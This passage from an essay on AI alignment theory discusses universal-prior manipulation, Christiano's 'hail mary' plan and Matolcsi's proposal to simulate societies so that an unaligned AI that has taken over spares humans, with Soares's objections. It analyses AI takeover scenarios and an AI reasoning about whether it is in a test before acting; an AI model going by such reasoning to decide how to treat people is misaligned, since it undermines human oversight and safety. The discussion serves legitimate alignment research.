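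Bostrom gives a reason to take the suggestion seriously. If there are moral truths, it is unclear why our species, with its accidents of evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding them than a typical member of the cosmic host, who would know far more than we do about almost everything else. He also thinks we may have reason to defer to others even without moral truths. If everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it.

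But the other passengers have asked, whereas a manipulating civilization makes its preference look like a forecast. Users who see the answer B think they have learned what the committee will type. They don't know that anyone has expressed a moral opinion, so they can't ask about the reasons for it or decide how much it should count. The opinions are also a poor sample, because they come from civilizations that were willing to lie.

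Users could get the same benefit openly by studying what civilizations tend to value, which is part of what Kosoy calls metacosmology. Some effects of other universes on the prior also involve no manipulation. The same commenter would like to use such a prior to compress photographs, because life in many universes probably produces legs, leaves and symmetrical bodies, and intelligent life probably produces wheels and rectangular buildings. These regularities would make the predictions more accurate.

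Users might want more from other civilizations than information. Christiano's "hail mary", a last-resort plan, would let the universal prior determine which goals control all of the future, and those would probably be some other civilization's goals. Xu suggests that the result might keep a fraction of human values, but this depends on "value handshakes", in which agents with different goals agree to pursue a mixture of them.

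A commenter objected that the hail mary has no obvious connection with this kind of trade, because it doesn't favour civilizations that trade over those that don't. Xu agreed that the point about trade was a separate observation. The plan therefore doesn't guarantee humans a share. They would get one only if they were lucky in which civilization won, or if that civilization had a reason to bargain with someone who shares human values.

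A small share of the universe is worth more to the users if a few resources can mostly satisfy their values. Suppose the hail mary has a 10 percent chance of giving them a thousandth of their universe and otherwise gives them nothing. If their values are linear in resources, it is worth 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of the best possible future, and they should try it only if their chance of reaching that future without help is below 1 in 10,000. But Bostrom observes that humans would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of 100. If a thousandth of the universe gives the users 90 percent of what they want, the hail mary is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and they should try it if their chance without help is below 9 percent.

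These figures assume that the users don't mind what happens to the rest of the universe. If the winning civilization filled it with suffering, even a generous share for the users might not make up for that.

The hail mary could also bring in civilizations that would otherwise abstain. The users know that they are inviting others to choose for them, so a respectful civilization could answer without deceiving anyone, and these users, at least, would have given the consent that Critch requires. If all 1,000 civilizations in the earlier example answered, the 10 indifferent ones would make up 1 percent of the total instead of a quarter. This helps only if the respectful civilizations care enough about the users' universe to take part. The users may also have no right to consent for everyone else who lives there.

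### A human plan to influence other worlds

Some humans would like to exert this kind of influence themselves. David Matolcsi, who wrote the story of the oracle that advises humanity to give up its territory, made such a proposal earlier the same year in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He supposes that in some worlds humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, then settles a large part of the universe. In other worlds, an AI with different aims takes control. He wants the people in the worlds where humanity succeeded to protect the people in the others.

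They would do this by running many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, convincing enough that a newly built AI could not tell them from reality. In each one, the simulators would wait for an AI to take over and then watch what it did. If it left the humans unharmed and changed its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed the humans, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before changing its code, the most it could expect would be a computer to run on.

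Now consider an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't know whether its world is real. Sparing the humans loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if it is in one of these simulations. If q is the probability that it is in one, and it ignores other kinds of simulation, sparing them pays if

10q > 1 − q

which means that q must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi expects q to be high, because a single successful civilization could run many simulations for every real takeover.

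The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had already argued that this kind of reasoning would not save humanity. Matolcsi quotes and answers three of his objections.

Soares's first objection is that the lucky worlds may be too rare, because success or failure may be almost entirely settled from our present position. If success would require 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, only one world in about 4 × 10^22 would succeed. Soares calculates that its inhabitants would struggle to secure a single star for the others, however much they offered in return. Matolcsi replies that the successful civilization could be any civilization roughly similar to ours, including one that took a different path 200 years ago. If success is moderately rare, the survivors can make up for it with more simulations and larger rewards.

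Soares also doubts that the survivors would know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would struggle to work out which one had killed the people they wanted to save. Matolcsi replies that running simulations would solve this, because the survivors could observe each AI, find out what it wants and give it that.

The third objection is that the survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves. Soares suggests this because he guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi thinks that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save Earth in another world, and that a small number of them could provide the resources for the whole scheme. He accepts that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who would be giving up ten planets to save one. His own reason for favoring the scheme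 is that he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

Matolcsi worries that this motive will fade after a million years of safety and that his future self will no longer think the rescue is worth ten planets, so he wants to commit himself now. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would just ignore the vow. Matolcsi thinks an adult would usually keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money.

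This disagreement matters for civilizations inside the universal prior because those able to manipulate an inductor are likely to be old and secure. Matolcsi's proposal is evidence that people can want to influence worlds they will never reach, even when their concern for those worlds starts with their own friends and families. But he wants this while he is in danger, and a civilization that is no longer in danger may have stopped wanting it by the time it is able to do it.

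Another commenter pointed out that an AI that wins can also run simulations. Its simulations would reward a young AI for pursuing its own goals, so a young AI that considered both kinds of simulation would have less reason to spare anyone. If humans succeed in only one world in 1,000 and run a million simulations there, the AI can match their total by running about 1,000 in each world where it wins. The commenter concluded that the share humans could bargain for would still be roughly proportional to their chance of winning. Matolcsi himself says there may be too many simulators with different goals, in which case the AI might ignore them all or obey some that don't care about humans.

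He sets ethical limits on the plan. He wants everyone in the simulations to end up glad to have existed and, if possible, the humans in them to be played by willing actors or by beings without consciousness. He rules out threats of torture. If an AI would use its reward of planets for something atrocious, he would refuse to give it that reward and try to agree on a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might accept more planets in return for hunting only robot foxes that can't feel anything.

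But the plan still depends on keeping the AI ignorant, because the AI has to bind itself permanently before it is intelligent enough to work out where it is. Matolcsi considers interfering with a simulated AI's thoughts so that it underestimates humanity's chances of success, although he is unsure whether this would be ethical. An inductor's user who faced an irreversible decision under these conditions would have good reason to refuse, however kind the people behind the plan were.

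One commenter expects that fully developed superintelligences would retaliate against anyone who tried to fool young ones. If so, at least one norm against deception would have some enforcement, and Matolcsi's simulators would be violating it. Matolcsi denied that he was threatening the AI or trying to fool it into acting against its own interests, saying he was offering a deal that would benefit it by its own standards. In that respect, his plan treats the AI as a helpful civilization would treat an inductor's users, but the AI would have to accept the deal before it could check whether the offer was real.
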